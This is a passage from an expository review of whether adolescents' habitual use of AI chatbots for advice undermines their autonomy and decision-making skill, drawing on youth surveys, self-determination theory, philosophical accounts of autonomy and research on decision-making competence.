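# Dependence on AI advisors for decisions and the development of adolescent autonomy

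## What adolescents ask AI advisors, and why it raises a question about autonomy

An AI advisor is a chatbot or assistant that a person asks for advice on what to do, believe or say. Many adolescents use general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini this way, asking about careers, clothes, diets, quarrels with friends and how to word messages. It is an open question whether habitually asking for advice harms a young person's autonomy, meaning the capacity to act from reasons and values one accepts as one's own. The habit might also lead to dependence, which is reliance so settled that the person decides markedly worse, or feels unable to decide, without the advisor. There is little evidence on adolescents themselves. Surveys describe what they ask and how they feel about it, but most experiments on the effects of AI advice have studied university students and adults.

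Gecker (2025), in *18-year-old rising freshman is trying to break his AI habit*, reported for the Associated Press on Kayla Chege, a 15-year-old honours student in Kansas. Chege asked ChatGPT about back-to-school shopping, makeup colours, low-calorie choices at a smoothie chain, and ideas for her sixteenth birthday party and her younger sister's birthday. She made a point of not using chatbots for homework and tried to ask only mundane questions, but she was still uneasy: "I think kids use AI to get out of thinking." Her rule left small personal choices to the chatbot, though these are choices a 15-year-old can get wrong without much harm.

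The worry is that people do not develop skills they do not practise. An adolescent who asks a chatbot to compare two options gets an answer but no practice in comparing, and so has a little more reason to ask next time. Eva Telzer, a psychologist and neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina who studies young people's use of AI, told Gecker of a concern that teenagers "no longer have trust in themselves to make a decision" and want a chatbot's approval before they accept an idea as sound. In *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, Zimmermann, who directs youth AI research at Common Sense Media, a US group that studies and campaigns on children's use of media, asks what children should learn to do for themselves, or with a trusted adult, while their habits and skills are still forming. The argument depends on two premises that are easy to accept too quickly: that asking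 the chatbot replaces the adolescent's own thinking instead of adding to it, and that the adolescent does not get the lost practice elsewhere.

The opposite hope is that a patient advisor, available at any hour and slow to judge, helps young people think problems through and leaves them less reliant on other people. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) includes accounts from teenagers that fit both the worry and the hope. A 14-year-old French boy asked a chatbot about a disagreement with a friend, and it advised him to go and talk to the friend. A 15-year-old, also French, said that a chatbot had helped him prepare for a test by asking good questions without giving him the answers. A 13-year-old Brazilian boy, whose parents worked long hours and who had no friends, took his physical and emotional troubles to an AI because he had few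 other people to ask. A 16-year-old Brazilian girl, too much in love to talk properly to the boy she liked, had ChatGPT write her replies to him. The worry and the hope differ on whether she would later find her own words or keep needing the chatbot's.

Such cases involve more than skill. Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to develop and function well. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions are one's own, competence is the sense of being able to do things effectively, and relatedness is the sense of connection to people who matter. The theory treats these as needs rather than preferences, so a person who lacks one should fare worse even without noticing the lack. A single request for advice can affect all three. The girl with the borrowed replies may feel more connected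 to the boy but no more competent, since she knows she didn't write the messages. If she had asked a friend instead, asking would have been part of that friendship.

### How common advice-seeking is

Surveys of young people's use of AI count several activities that look alike from outside. Advice on a decision helps someone choose between courses of action, while homework help serves a task that a teacher has set. Companionship is conversation for its own sake, and emotional support is meant to make someone feel better. Two teenagers in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, show how close these activities are. McKenzie Craig, 17, asks a chatbot to prioritize her tasks when she has too many, which is advice on a decision, and also has one comment on her essays. Arjun Sharda, 15, was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that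 he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right, which was a request for reassurance because he had nothing to decide.

The Pew survey of US teenagers barely covers decisions. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, using a panel that represents the country's households. Some 64% used chatbots. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 57% said they had used chatbots to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 12% to "get emotional support or advice". The last item combines support and advice, and "emotional" may apply to both, so a teenager who had asked a chatbot which courses to take could honestly have answered no. Some teenagers share adults' worry about lost thinking. Among the quarter who expected AI to harm society, 34% gave overreliance or the loss of critical thinking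 or creativity as the main reason, compared with 25% who gave lost jobs.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and asked how often they used AI for "getting advice on decisions about your future or goals". Among those who used AI, 49% had done so, or about 42% of the whole sample. The share was higher among Latino (58%) and Black (56%) users than among White users (44%). Most who sought such advice did so rarely, with 5% of AI users asking daily and another 10% weekly. The survey also asked separately about schoolwork, health, social practice and feelings, so these uses can be compared.

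| Purpose | AI users aged 9–12 who have tried it | Aged 13–15 | Aged 16–17 | All children who would ask a chatbot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork or homework | 74% | 91% | 94% | 23% |
| Health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% | 12% |
| Decisions about future or goals | 36% | 54% | 64% | 5% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% | no figure |
| Feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% | 5% |

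Trying a chatbot for advice is therefore far more common than preferring one, and for most of the children it supplements advice from people. On decisions about their future, 75% would go first to a trusted adult and 14% to a friend.

Much of the gap between Pew's 12% and Common Sense Media's 49% comes from differences in method. Pew's figure is a share of all teenagers, and among chatbot users alone it is 18%. Common Sense Media also defined AI broadly, to include image generators, writing assistants and the summaries that search engines show above their results, so a child who had read a search summary about a college might count as having taken AI advice. Asking about decisions will also pick up uses that asking about emotional support misses.

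*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), by Bickham and colleagues at the Digital Wellness Lab of Boston Children's Hospital, reports a survey of 1,010 teenagers in the United States, 928 in Brazil and 1,076 in France, conducted in November and December 2025. All were 13 to 17, had used a chatbot before and belonged to a commercial survey network, so the results describe chatbot users who volunteer for surveys, not all adolescents in the three countries. According to the questionnaire, Google sponsored the study, and the lead researcher has done paid consulting for the company. Respondents reported how often they used chatbots "to get personal advice" on five topics. Among those who had ever sought such advice, 32% in the United States, 38% in Brazil and 14% in France asked often or almost always about college or career planning, and 27%, 27% and 12% asked that often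 about relationships.

At least half in each country had also raised the same topic with a parent or friend. In the United States and Brazil, 59% agreed that the chatbot's advice had helped them make a more informed decision, compared with 37% in France. Bickham and colleagues also report that about four in five of the American and Brazilian teenagers who acted on the advice thought it had improved their situation. These are the judgements of teenagers who cannot know how things would have gone had they decided alone.

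The figures reported in October 2026 concern chatbot use in general. OPB reported another Common Sense Media survey, in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, and nearly three-quarters had by the age of 13. The group's March survey had put chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds at 58%, so the two estimates differ by about ten points. OPB also described a study by the JED Foundation, a US mental health charity, in which 90% of some 5,500 students had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. According to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled with the charity, so they were not a random sample.

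HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a survey a year earlier. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reported that 70% of US teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two-thirds of those did so in ways it classes as offloading critical thinking. These figures don't measure how many adolescents let a chatbot make their decisions, though public discussion often treats the figures as if they did.

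The three-country survey asked teenagers whether they agreed with the statement "I feel the need to consult an AI chatbot before making decisions." In the United States, 49% of daily chatbot users agreed, compared with 18% of those who used chatbots less often. The shares were 53% and 30% in Brazil, and 33% and 18% in France. Common Sense Media found a smaller gap on a similar measure. Among all young AI users, 77% said that they usually try to solve a question themselves before using AI, compared with 65% of daily users. Teenagers who feel the need to consult a chatbot may still be able to decide without one, and a careful teenager who likes second opinions might agree with the statement. Still, about half of American daily users agreed, which is a large share and the best reason in these surveys to take the worry about dependence seriously.

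### How to read the studies

Teenagers who already doubt their own judgement may turn to chatbots more often, so the gap between daily and occasional users does not show that daily use creates the need. Kayla Anderson, who led the JED study, gave OPB the same caution about her finding that students who use AI when in distress report worse mental health. She said the AI use might contribute to the distress, or the distress might lead to the AI use. Both studies are cross-sectional, meaning they measure everyone once. A longitudinal study measures the same people at least twice, so it can show whether heavy use comes before or after a loss of confidence. Even then, something else, such as a move to a new school, may cause both.

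A randomised experiment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets the AI advisor. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the advisor. But these experiments are usually short, and one may last only an hour, whereas the worry is about a habit that lasts for years.

Two numbers recur in this research. The correlation r describes how closely two measures go together, from −1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in perfect step). Its square gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so an r of 0.2 between AI use and self-doubt would mean that they share 4%, leaving 96% of the differences in self-doubt to other things. The standardised difference g compares the averages of two groups:

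g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups. J is a correction factor slightly below 1, used because estimates from small samples tend to be too large. Dividing by s allows results from tests with different scales to be compared. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group outscores about 69% of the lower group.

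A meta-analysis averages the r or g values from many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and estimates how much the results differ beyond chance. Pooling makes up for small samples but doesn't correct other flaws in the studies, so a meta-analysis of fifty cross-sectional studies still provides only cross-sectional evidence.

Research on parents adds a further complication, because a difference between families may not match the change within one family over time. Adolescents with controlling parents may be more anxious on average than other adolescents, even if a given adolescent is no more anxious in months when their parents are more controlling than usual. Similarly, fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they are more practised, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. To separate the two effects, researchers measure each family several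 times and compare each measurement with that family's average.

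## Autonomy: acting by one's own will and deciding alone

Self-determination theory equates autonomy with volition, which means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts. This differs from independence, which means deciding or acting without help from others. A teenager who gladly takes advice can be autonomous without being independent, and one who decides alone because nobody will help may not be autonomous. Reading the survey figures as a measure of lost autonomy, with more frequent chatbot use meaning less autonomy, assumes that autonomy is the same as independence.

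Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024), in *Autonomy in adolescence*, trace autonomy as independence to the psychoanalyst Peter Blos, who thought that adolescents must give up an idealised picture of their parents and stop needing their approval. Independence describes a relationship, and an adolescent can have too much or too little of it for their age. Autonomy as volition describes how well a person's actions fit their own values, and is compatible with relying on other people. The opposite of volition is acting under pressure, whether from a parent's threat or one's own guilt.

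Confusing acting by one's own will with deciding alone has produced contradictory findings. Beyers and colleagues describe two studies of Dutch adolescents that both measured "emotional autonomy". One linked it to depressed mood and physical complaints, the other to higher self-esteem and less depression. They conclude that the two questionnaires measured different things under the same name. In his doctoral research, Beyers followed 309 adolescents from age 13 to 17. About half were already as emotionally independent of their parents at 13 as the rest became by 15, and this half reported more stress and deviant behaviour.

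The same review reports a study of leaving home that compared independence with volition. Among 224 Belgians aged about 23, those who had moved out were more satisfied with how they lived than those still with their parents. Moving out no longer made a difference to well-being once the researchers accounted for whether people had freely chosen their situation. But those who had moved out were also more likely to have chosen freely (r = 0.39), so independence may still help by giving people more chances to live as they want.

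### How researchers separated independence from volition

Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2007), in *Conceptualizing Parental Autonomy Support*, compared parents who promote independence with parents who promote volition. They gave questionnaires in Belgium to 390 first-year psychology students and 495 students of education and law, all aged 17 to 25, and to 153 secondary-school pupils aged 14 to 16. Respondents rated statements about their parents, such as "pushes me to think independently" for independence and "is usually willing to consider things from my point of view" for volition. They also reported on their self-esteem, depressive feelings and social life, which the researchers combined into one measure of adjustment.

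Parents who promoted volition also tended to promote independence (r between 0.32 and 0.47), so the researchers put both into one statistical model. Each coefficient, β, is the number of standard deviations by which adjustment differs when one predictor is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same. For promoting volition, β was 0.21 and 0.34 in the two groups of students and 0.46 among the pupils. For promoting independence, it was 0.05, 0.05 and −0.15, none distinguishable from zero. The models, which also included gender, accounted for only 9% to 16% of the differences in adjustment.

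The finding is narrower than the names of the two scales suggest, because both scales measure ways of encouraging independence. Four of the six statements in the final volition scale are about permission, such as "allows me to decide things for myself", and a parent who allows that is also granting independence in the everyday sense. Several statements in the independence scale describe a parent who urges or pushes. The three samples show most clearly that adolescents whose parents let them choose report doing better, and that being pushed to be independent adds nothing.

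For *On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning* (2012), Van Petegem, Beyers and colleagues surveyed 707 Belgian pupils aged 14 to 20. The pupils rated who decides each of 20 matters, such as clothes, smoking and which friends to see, on a scale from "my parents alone" to "I alone". Each pupil then listed the three matters they decided most independently and rated possible reasons for doing so, and did the same for the three matters their parents influenced most.

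The reasons were of three kinds, which self-determination theory orders by how far people have made them their own. An external reason is pressure from others, such as a threat of punishment. An introjected reason is pressure people put on themselves, such as wanting to avoid guilt. An identified reason is one the person accepts, such as the matter being personally important. The table gives β wherever it differed reliably from zero. Problem behaviour means drinking and rule-breaking, and intimacy means closeness to a best friend or romantic partner.

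| What the pupil reported | Well-being | Problem behaviour | Intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding more matters alone | none | 0.33 | none |
| Deciding alone because it matters personally | none | none | 0.30 |
| Deciding alone to avoid feeling bad | none | none | none |
| Deciding alone because others force it | −0.26 | none | −0.15 |
| Relying on parents because their view matters | 0.29 | −0.18 | none |
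| Relying on parents to avoid feeling bad | −0.26 | none | none |
| Relying on parents because they force it | none | 0.28 | none |

Pupils who relied on their parents willingly were doing well, while those who decided alone because they had to were doing badly. The amount of independence itself was associated only with more trouble. Older pupils decided more matters alone (r = 0.26), but they also relied on their parents more willingly (r = 0.13), so growing up seems to involve becoming more willing to take advice as well as needing less of it.

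The study is cross-sectional and relies on pupils' own reports. Pupils who drink may shut their parents out of decisions, which would link independence to problem behaviour even if independence did not cause it. Unhappiness may also make pupils feel pressured by everything. The study gives stronger evidence that the amount of independence is separate from the reasons behind it, since that finding does not depend on which causes which.

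Parents' behaviour divides in the same way. Fousiani, Van Petegem and colleagues (2014) studied 658 Belgian and Greek adolescents aged 13 to 20. According to the review by Beyers and colleagues, adolescents whose parents promoted independence decided more matters alone. Those whose parents supported volition acted more willingly, whether they decided alone or relied on their parents.

### Four ways of choosing school subjects

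Crossing independence with volition gives four cases. The pupils in this table are invented, and each is choosing subjects for the next school year.

| | Willingly | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Decides alone** | Jonas, 16, chooses biology without consulting anyone, because he likes it and wants the choice to be his. | Marta, 15, would like to talk it over, but her parents say that she is old enough to manage her own affairs. |
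| **Decides with help** | Daniel, 16, gladly asks an AI advisor what each subject involves and which would suit him, and takes its suggestion because it fits what he cares about. | Ruth, 15, asks an AI advisor because she no longer trusts her own judgement, and feels anxious until it has told her what to take. |

An observer who saw only what the four did would group Daniel with Ruth, because both asked a chatbot and took its suggestion. Marta's situation resembles the one associated with low well-being in the Belgian study, but the same observer would see her as a model self-reliant teenager.

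Ruth is the hardest to place, and her trouble concerns competence as much as autonomy. Nobody forces her to ask, and she might say that she wants to. In self-determination theory, however, asking in order to escape anxiety is an introjected reason, which is a form of pressure even though it comes from inside. If she asked because a chatbot knows more than she does about university entry requirements, she would belong with Daniel, since deferring to a better-informed advisor can be reasonable.

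The Belgian studies were about parents, so applying them to AI advisors is an analogy. A parent can withdraw a privilege or be disappointed, so some of the pressures that pupils reported may have no counterpart with a chatbot. Ruth's kind of pressure doesn't require another person to apply it, so it could also arise with a chatbot.

### When a person's values are still forming

If autonomy means acting on one's own values, an autonomous person must have some. An adolescent's values may be recent, borrowed or likely to change within months, and some philosophical accounts of autonomy accommodate this better than others.

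In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) looked for a person's own will in their desires about their other desires. An addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, and if he takes the drug, he acts against his own will. On this account, people have free will when they act on the desire they want to act on. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report that he placed children in this class along with nonhuman animals. That cannot be right for adolescents, since Kayla Chege, the 15-year-old who keeps chatbots out of her homework, has firm views on which of her desires she should act on.

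Frankfurt's test fits Chege and Daniel, who is content to be someone who asks. It works less well when the higher-order wishes are in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sets out two objections that bear on the young. In the first, a hypnotist implants both a desire and the wish to have it, and the victim passes the test. The second uses the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to the city that suits his career, and rarely forms interests of her own. She fully endorses her deference, so she is autonomous by Frankfurt's test, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

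An adolescent version would be a boy who happily wears, studies and says whatever a chatbot suggests and has never found out what he would prefer. A questionnaire about motives might well classify him as acting willingly. This is a weakness in treating volition as the whole of autonomy, and it is worse for the young, who have had less time to form the preferences that their choices are supposed to express.

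One solution, from the philosopher John Christman, is to count a desire as a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it arose. Paul Benson, another philosopher, objected with the case of an 18-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but feels bad about herself for lacking the right look and spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance. She has absorbed the standard so deeply that she probably would not have resisted it even if she had watched it form. Any adolescent who judges an influence by values it helped to shape faces the same difficulty.

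Relational accounts of autonomy start from the observation that people form their values among other people. Mackenzie and Stoljar (2000), in *Relational autonomy*, collected work on how oppression can impair autonomy and on how autonomy is linked to memory, imagination and self-worth. They defined relational accounts as sharing the belief that people are socially embedded and form their identities within relationships. The definition is broad, and Baumann (2008) remarks that most theories of autonomy now meet it. Relational accounts criticize the ideal of the self-made man who needs nobody. If the relational view is right, seeking advice is not in itself a failure for a teenager, because people become autonomous through parents, teachers and friends.

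Relational theorists disagree about whether relationships only help produce autonomy or are part of what it is. On the causal view, an advisor affects a person's autonomy by strengthening or weakening their capacities. Diana Meyers describes those capacities as skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction, and holds that an authentic self emerges as a person uses them. Her account suits an adolescent better than Frankfurt's test because it requires practice at finding out what one values rather than a finished set of values. The boy who adopts every suggestion falls short by this standard, however happy he is, because he isn't using these skills.

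The constitutive view makes outside conditions part of the definition of autonomy. On one version, a person chooses autonomously only if they have a wide enough range of significant options. The 13-year-old Brazilian took his troubles to an AI because he had few other people to ask. Even if he did so gladly, having so few alternatives would still limit his autonomy. Some relational theorists add that an autonomous person must have self-respect or a robust sense of their own worth. This requirement explains what is wrong in Ruth's case more directly than a theory of desires can, because she may endorse her asking but has stopped treating her own judgement as worth consulting.

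The American philosopher Joel Feinberg avoided the question of whose values a child now has by considering the adult the child will become. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, explains that Feinberg argued that children hold certain adult rights, such as freedom of religion, in trust. A two-month-old cannot walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would already be violating her future right to do so. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) adds that Feinberg's trustee guards the child's rights partly against the child. This is relevant to AI advisors because an adolescent may hand over decisions without anyone pressing them to.

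How much a child's right to an open future protects depends on how one reads it. Millum distinguishes four things that an upbringing can affect: capacities, skills, options and preferences. On a strong reading, a child has a right to every feasible option that an autonomous adult might permissibly choose. On a moderate reading, the right covers a reasonable range of skills and options, and on a weak one it covers only the capacities needed to exercise adult rights. Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning could support only the strong reading, which has implausible consequences, and that it fails to support even that. On Millum's account, cutting off a baby's legs is wrong because it injures the baby now and destroys a capacity, so we can learn little about options from this example. Millum also argues that a future adult's right to decide does not show that nobody may decide for the child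 today.

Millum's criticism does not refute the weak reading, which is enough to support the worry about AI advisors. If constant advice left someone unable to decide without it, they would have lost a capacity that hardly anyone thinks a child may be deprived of. Letting a chatbot choose one's school subjects is a different loss, because it may close off some careers without impairing the ability to choose. Of the three approaches, Feinberg's is best suited to unsettled values, but it provides no way to tell whether an adolescent is acting autonomously now, and a 16-year-old already has some autonomy to respect.

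### Is autonomy a Western value?

Some cross-cultural psychologists doubt that autonomy benefits people everywhere. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama contrast societies where people express themselves through personal achievement and independence with those where they do so by meeting obligations and keeping harmony with their group. *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2013) reviews the evidence behind this view. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, Anglo-American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves. Choices made by a mother or by classmates motivated Asian American children more than they motivated Anglo-American children. If autonomy means choosing alone, a campaign to protect it could impose one culture's ideal on families who do not share it.

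Defenders of self-determination theory reply that these findings concern independence rather than volition. A child who trusts her mother may willingly accept her mother's choice, and so act by her own will without deciding alone. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked 573 Chinese adolescents, about 16 years old on average, from cities and the countryside, much the same questions as the Belgian study. How much they decided alone was unrelated to their well-being (β = −0.02). Adolescents who decided alone more willingly had higher well-being (β = 0.17), as did those who relied on their parents more willingly (β = 0.26). The pattern was the same whether or not the adolescents held strongly collectivist views.

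The reply answers the objection for volition but not for independence. Beyers and colleagues cite a comparison of early adolescents in which increases in independence were associated with increases in well-being in the United States but not in China. For volition, a meta-analysis of 238 studies, *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2024), found that autonomy-supportive parenting was associated with children's well-being across regions and degrees of national individualism. This does not mean that people everywhere feel free in the same circumstances. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) call their position "universalism without uniformity", because children may interpret the same parental behaviour as support or control.

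### What a count of requests leaves out

Van Petegem and colleagues found only weak correlations between how much pupils decided alone and their reasons for doing so. The strongest was −0.19, which means the two measures shared less than 4% of their variation. The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about whether pupils relied on their parents freely from how often they did so. There is no evident reason to expect a count of questions to a chatbot to be more informative. Common Sense Media found that 5% of young AI users ask daily for advice about their future, but this figure does not distinguish those who ask freely from those who do not. Those who seldom ask may also include some who are not acting by their own will. Calling the higher share of advice-seekers among Latino and Black users a gap in autonomy would repeat the mistake of judging everyone by independence.

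Counting how often adolescents consult AI also treats every question as equally important. Meyers distinguishes autonomy in particular situations from autonomy over the direction of one's life, such as whether to pursue a career or have children. A girl who asks a chatbot about her clothes every morning may still use her own judgment on those larger questions, while a boy who consults one only once may let it decide whether he leaves school.

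The statement in the three-country survey about feeling "the need to consult" a chatbot before deciding comes closer, because a need can be a form of pressure. It still leaves out the reason, which the Belgian study's method would supply by having adolescents write down the decisions for which they rely most on a chatbot and then rate why. Even that would show only how willingly they ask. Daniel could ask willingly for years and find at 20 that he cannot compare two courses by himself. Neither his motives nor the number of his questions would have shown this loss of skill.

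## Decision-making skill and how adolescents acquire it

Someone who decides well finds the options, foresees their consequences, weighs them by their own values, judges any advice, commits to a choice and learns from the outcome. A person can be good at one of these steps and bad at another, and an AI advisor can take over some steps more fully than others. The table uses the example of Nadia, an invented 15-year-old pupil who is thinking of dropping physics.

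| Step | What Nadia has to do | What an AI advisor can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Finding options | Notice that she could also change sets, get a tutor or wait until after the exam | Nearly all of it |
| Foreseeing consequences | Work out which university courses would close to her, and how she would feel about leaving a class her friends are in | The facts about entry requirements, but only a guess at her feelings |
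| Weighing by her values | Decide how much a possible career in engineering matters beside four hours a week of misery | The comparison, using her priorities if she states them and others if she doesn't |
| Judging advice | Ask what her teacher, her mother and the chatbot base their advice on, and where each could be wrong | A check on other people's advice, but no independent check on its own |
| Committing | Hand in the form and stop reopening the question | A recommendation |
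| Learning from the outcome | Compare how things stand in spring with what she expected | A record of her reasons, and questions about them |

An adolescent can easily let a chatbot weigh her priorities for her without noticing. Suppose Nadia asks only whether she should drop physics, and the chatbot recommends continuing so that her career options stay open. The chatbot has ranked those options above her present unhappiness. She may agree with that ranking, but she has not had to work it out.

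Handing over the early steps also affects the last one, because people learn from an outcome by comparing it with what they expected. If Nadia predicts that she will spend the free hours on maths and then spends them on her phone, she learns something about her predictions. If she had followed a recommendation instead, a bad outcome might usefully teach her to trust the chatbot less, but she would have no prediction of her own to correct.

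### How psychologists test the skill

In *Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) define decision-making competence as the ability to make better decisions, as judged by the principles of rational-choice models. Their tests therefore check whether people's answers fit the facts and one another, rather than whether their choices turned out well, which depends partly on luck. One type of item describes the same thing in two ways. *The Fatalistic Decision Maker*, a study of older adults, gives the example of ground beef labelled either "20% fat" or "80% lean". Anyone who prefers the beef under one label is reacting to the wording. The two versions appear in separate sets of questions, and people score higher the less the wording affects their answers.

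The version for young people has six tasks, which *Greater decision-making competence is associated with greater expected-value sensitivity* (Parker and Weller, 2015) describes in detail. The last column of the table shows the underlying skills as *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults* explains them.

| Task | What the young person does | Underlying skill |
|---|---|---|
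| Resistance to framing | Answers five pairs of questions that differ only in wording, such as a condom's success rate or its failure rate | Assessing values |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Decides in two problems whether to give up on something after an investment that nobody can recover | Assessing values |
| Consistency in risk perception | Estimates related risks, such as dying within a year and dying before 30 | Assessing beliefs |
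| Recognising social norms | Guesses how many of 100 people their age think stealing is sometimes all right | Assessing beliefs |
| Applying decision rules | Uses given rules to make seven choices among products | Combining beliefs and values |
| Under- and overconfidence | Answers 42 true-or-false questions and rates how sure they are of each answer | Knowing what one knows |

Nadia would fail the second task if she kept physics only because she had already spent two years on it. But none of the tasks measures whether she can think of options, question an advisor, stick to a choice or learn from a result. A pupil who had stopped looking for options because a chatbot always listed them might score as well as before. The confidence task is the most relevant to the worry that teenagers no longer trust themselves, but its score is the absolute gap between how sure people are and how often they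 are right, so underconfidence and overconfidence of the same size get the same score.

To see whether competence shows up in other choices, Parker and Weller used hypothetical gambles with 525 Americans aged about 19. Rational-choice models rank gambles by expected value:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Each x is a possible gain or loss and each p is its probability. A 50% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $50, which is more than a certain $40 but less than a certain $60. People with higher competence scores chose the option with the better expected value more often (r = 0.28), especially when the gambles involved losses (r = 0.31, compared with 0.15 for gains). Their scores were unrelated to how much risk they took overall (r = 0.01). Competence on this measure is therefore different from caution, and a test that rewarded adolescents for avoiding risk would not capture it. Scores on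 the sunk-cost task alone were unrelated to these choices (r = 0.01), perhaps because its two problems don't measure the skill reliably.

In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues measured competence with the youth version at 19 and an adult version at 30, and their results suggest that it also persists from one age to the other. This does not mean that the skill is fixed by 19, because everyone can improve while keeping the same rank.

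### What matures when

Children can choose consistently by early adolescence. In *Decision-Making by Children*, Lundberg, Romich and Tsang cite experiments in which 11-year-olds' choices rarely contradicted one another, so a single stable ranking of the options could explain them. Learning to weigh likely and unlikely events correctly takes longer.

How decision-making develops later depends on the conditions in which a person chooses. Psychologists call thinking in calm conditions "cold", and choosing under excitement, strong emotion or pressure from friends "hot". In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) compared the two in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries, including China, Colombia, India, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. For cold thinking, they measured how well people repeated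 digits backwards, held things in working memory and produced words quickly. For psychosocial maturity, which governs hot decisions, they combined a questionnaire about resisting friends with tests of whether people would wait for rewards, learn to avoid card decks that led to losses, and pause before the first move in a puzzle.

Scores for cold thinking rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little. Psychosocial maturity rose steadily past 18. The pattern for maturity varied more between countries. Maturity showed no reliable change with age in Jordan and Kenya, and it fell after the mid-20s in Colombia. Across the whole sample, age accounted for only 9% of the differences in psychosocial maturity, so many 16-year-olds must have outscored many adults. Icenogle and colleagues suggest a legal threshold of about 16 for unhurried decisions and 18 or later for decisions where emotion or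 pressure may distort judgement.

The exact ages depend on the measure. Big Think's *At what age do adolescents and teenagers begin to think like adults?* reports a study in which executive function, the abilities people use to direct their thoughts towards a goal, reached adult levels between 18 and 20. In *Around the World, Adolescence Is a Time of Heightened Sensation Seeking*, self-regulation levelled off between 23 and 26, while the appetite for new and intense experiences peaked at 19.

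Nadia is therefore probably almost as able as an adult to compare courses on a quiet Sunday, but less steady than an adult would be if three friends dropped physics in front of her. However, Icenogle and colleagues used short tests and compared different people at each age. Holding seven facts in mind does not mean knowing which ones matter to a choice of subjects, and an adolescent has had little time to learn that.

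### Advice against experience

Advice can spare people a painful lesson, as when a warning keeps a child from touching a hot stove. *Developmental Changes in Learning*, a review of how young people learn from rewards, describes two ways advice can affect later learning. It may change only a person's initial expectation, which experience then corrects. Or it may continue to bias how the person interprets each result, so that experience corrects bad advice slowly or not at all.

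An experiment in New York tested for this lasting effect in 30 children aged 6 to 12, 31 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 26 adults aged 18 to 34. Participants helped a cartoon mouse find cheese by choosing between two holes. In one pair, the better hole had the cheese 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. In two other pairs, the rates were 70% and 30%. An on-screen message falsely recommended one of the 30% holes. Participants saw each pair 60 times and learned after every choice whether they had found the cheese. They then chose between new combinations of holes, without feedback.

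Offered the recommended hole and another that was equally poor, adults still chose the recommended one 81% of the time. Children did so 61% of the time and adolescents 54%, close to the 50% that chance would produce. The researchers explained the difference with a standard model of learning:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × [r − Q(old)]

Q is how good a person expects a hole to be, r is 1 for cheese and 0 for none, and α sets how far one result moves the expectation. With Q at 0.5 and α at 0.2, cheese raises the expectation to 0.6 and an empty hole lowers it to 0.4. This model best fitted the choices of the children and adolescents. The adults went on believing advice that their own results had contradicted, and their choices fitted a version that multiplies the effect of good results from the recommended hole by a bias factor and divides the effect of bad ones by it. If that factor is 2, cheese raises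 the expectation to 0.7 and an empty hole lowers it only to 0.45.

This result counts against the idea that adolescents are especially likely to let bad advice override what they see for themselves. It doesn't show that they are better learners in general, since the adults did better on the holes that came without a hint. All three groups also followed the recommendation at first, and the adolescents abandoned it only after repeated, immediate feedback, which a pupil who follows poor advice about physics doesn't get.

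The printed hint was not attributed to anyone, and the source of advice can affect how much people follow it. Lourenco, Decker and colleagues (2015) found in *Consider the Source* that both adolescents and young adults followed advice from older adults more than advice from peers. Adolescents may treat a chatbot like an older adult, like a peer, or like neither.

### Who decides in families

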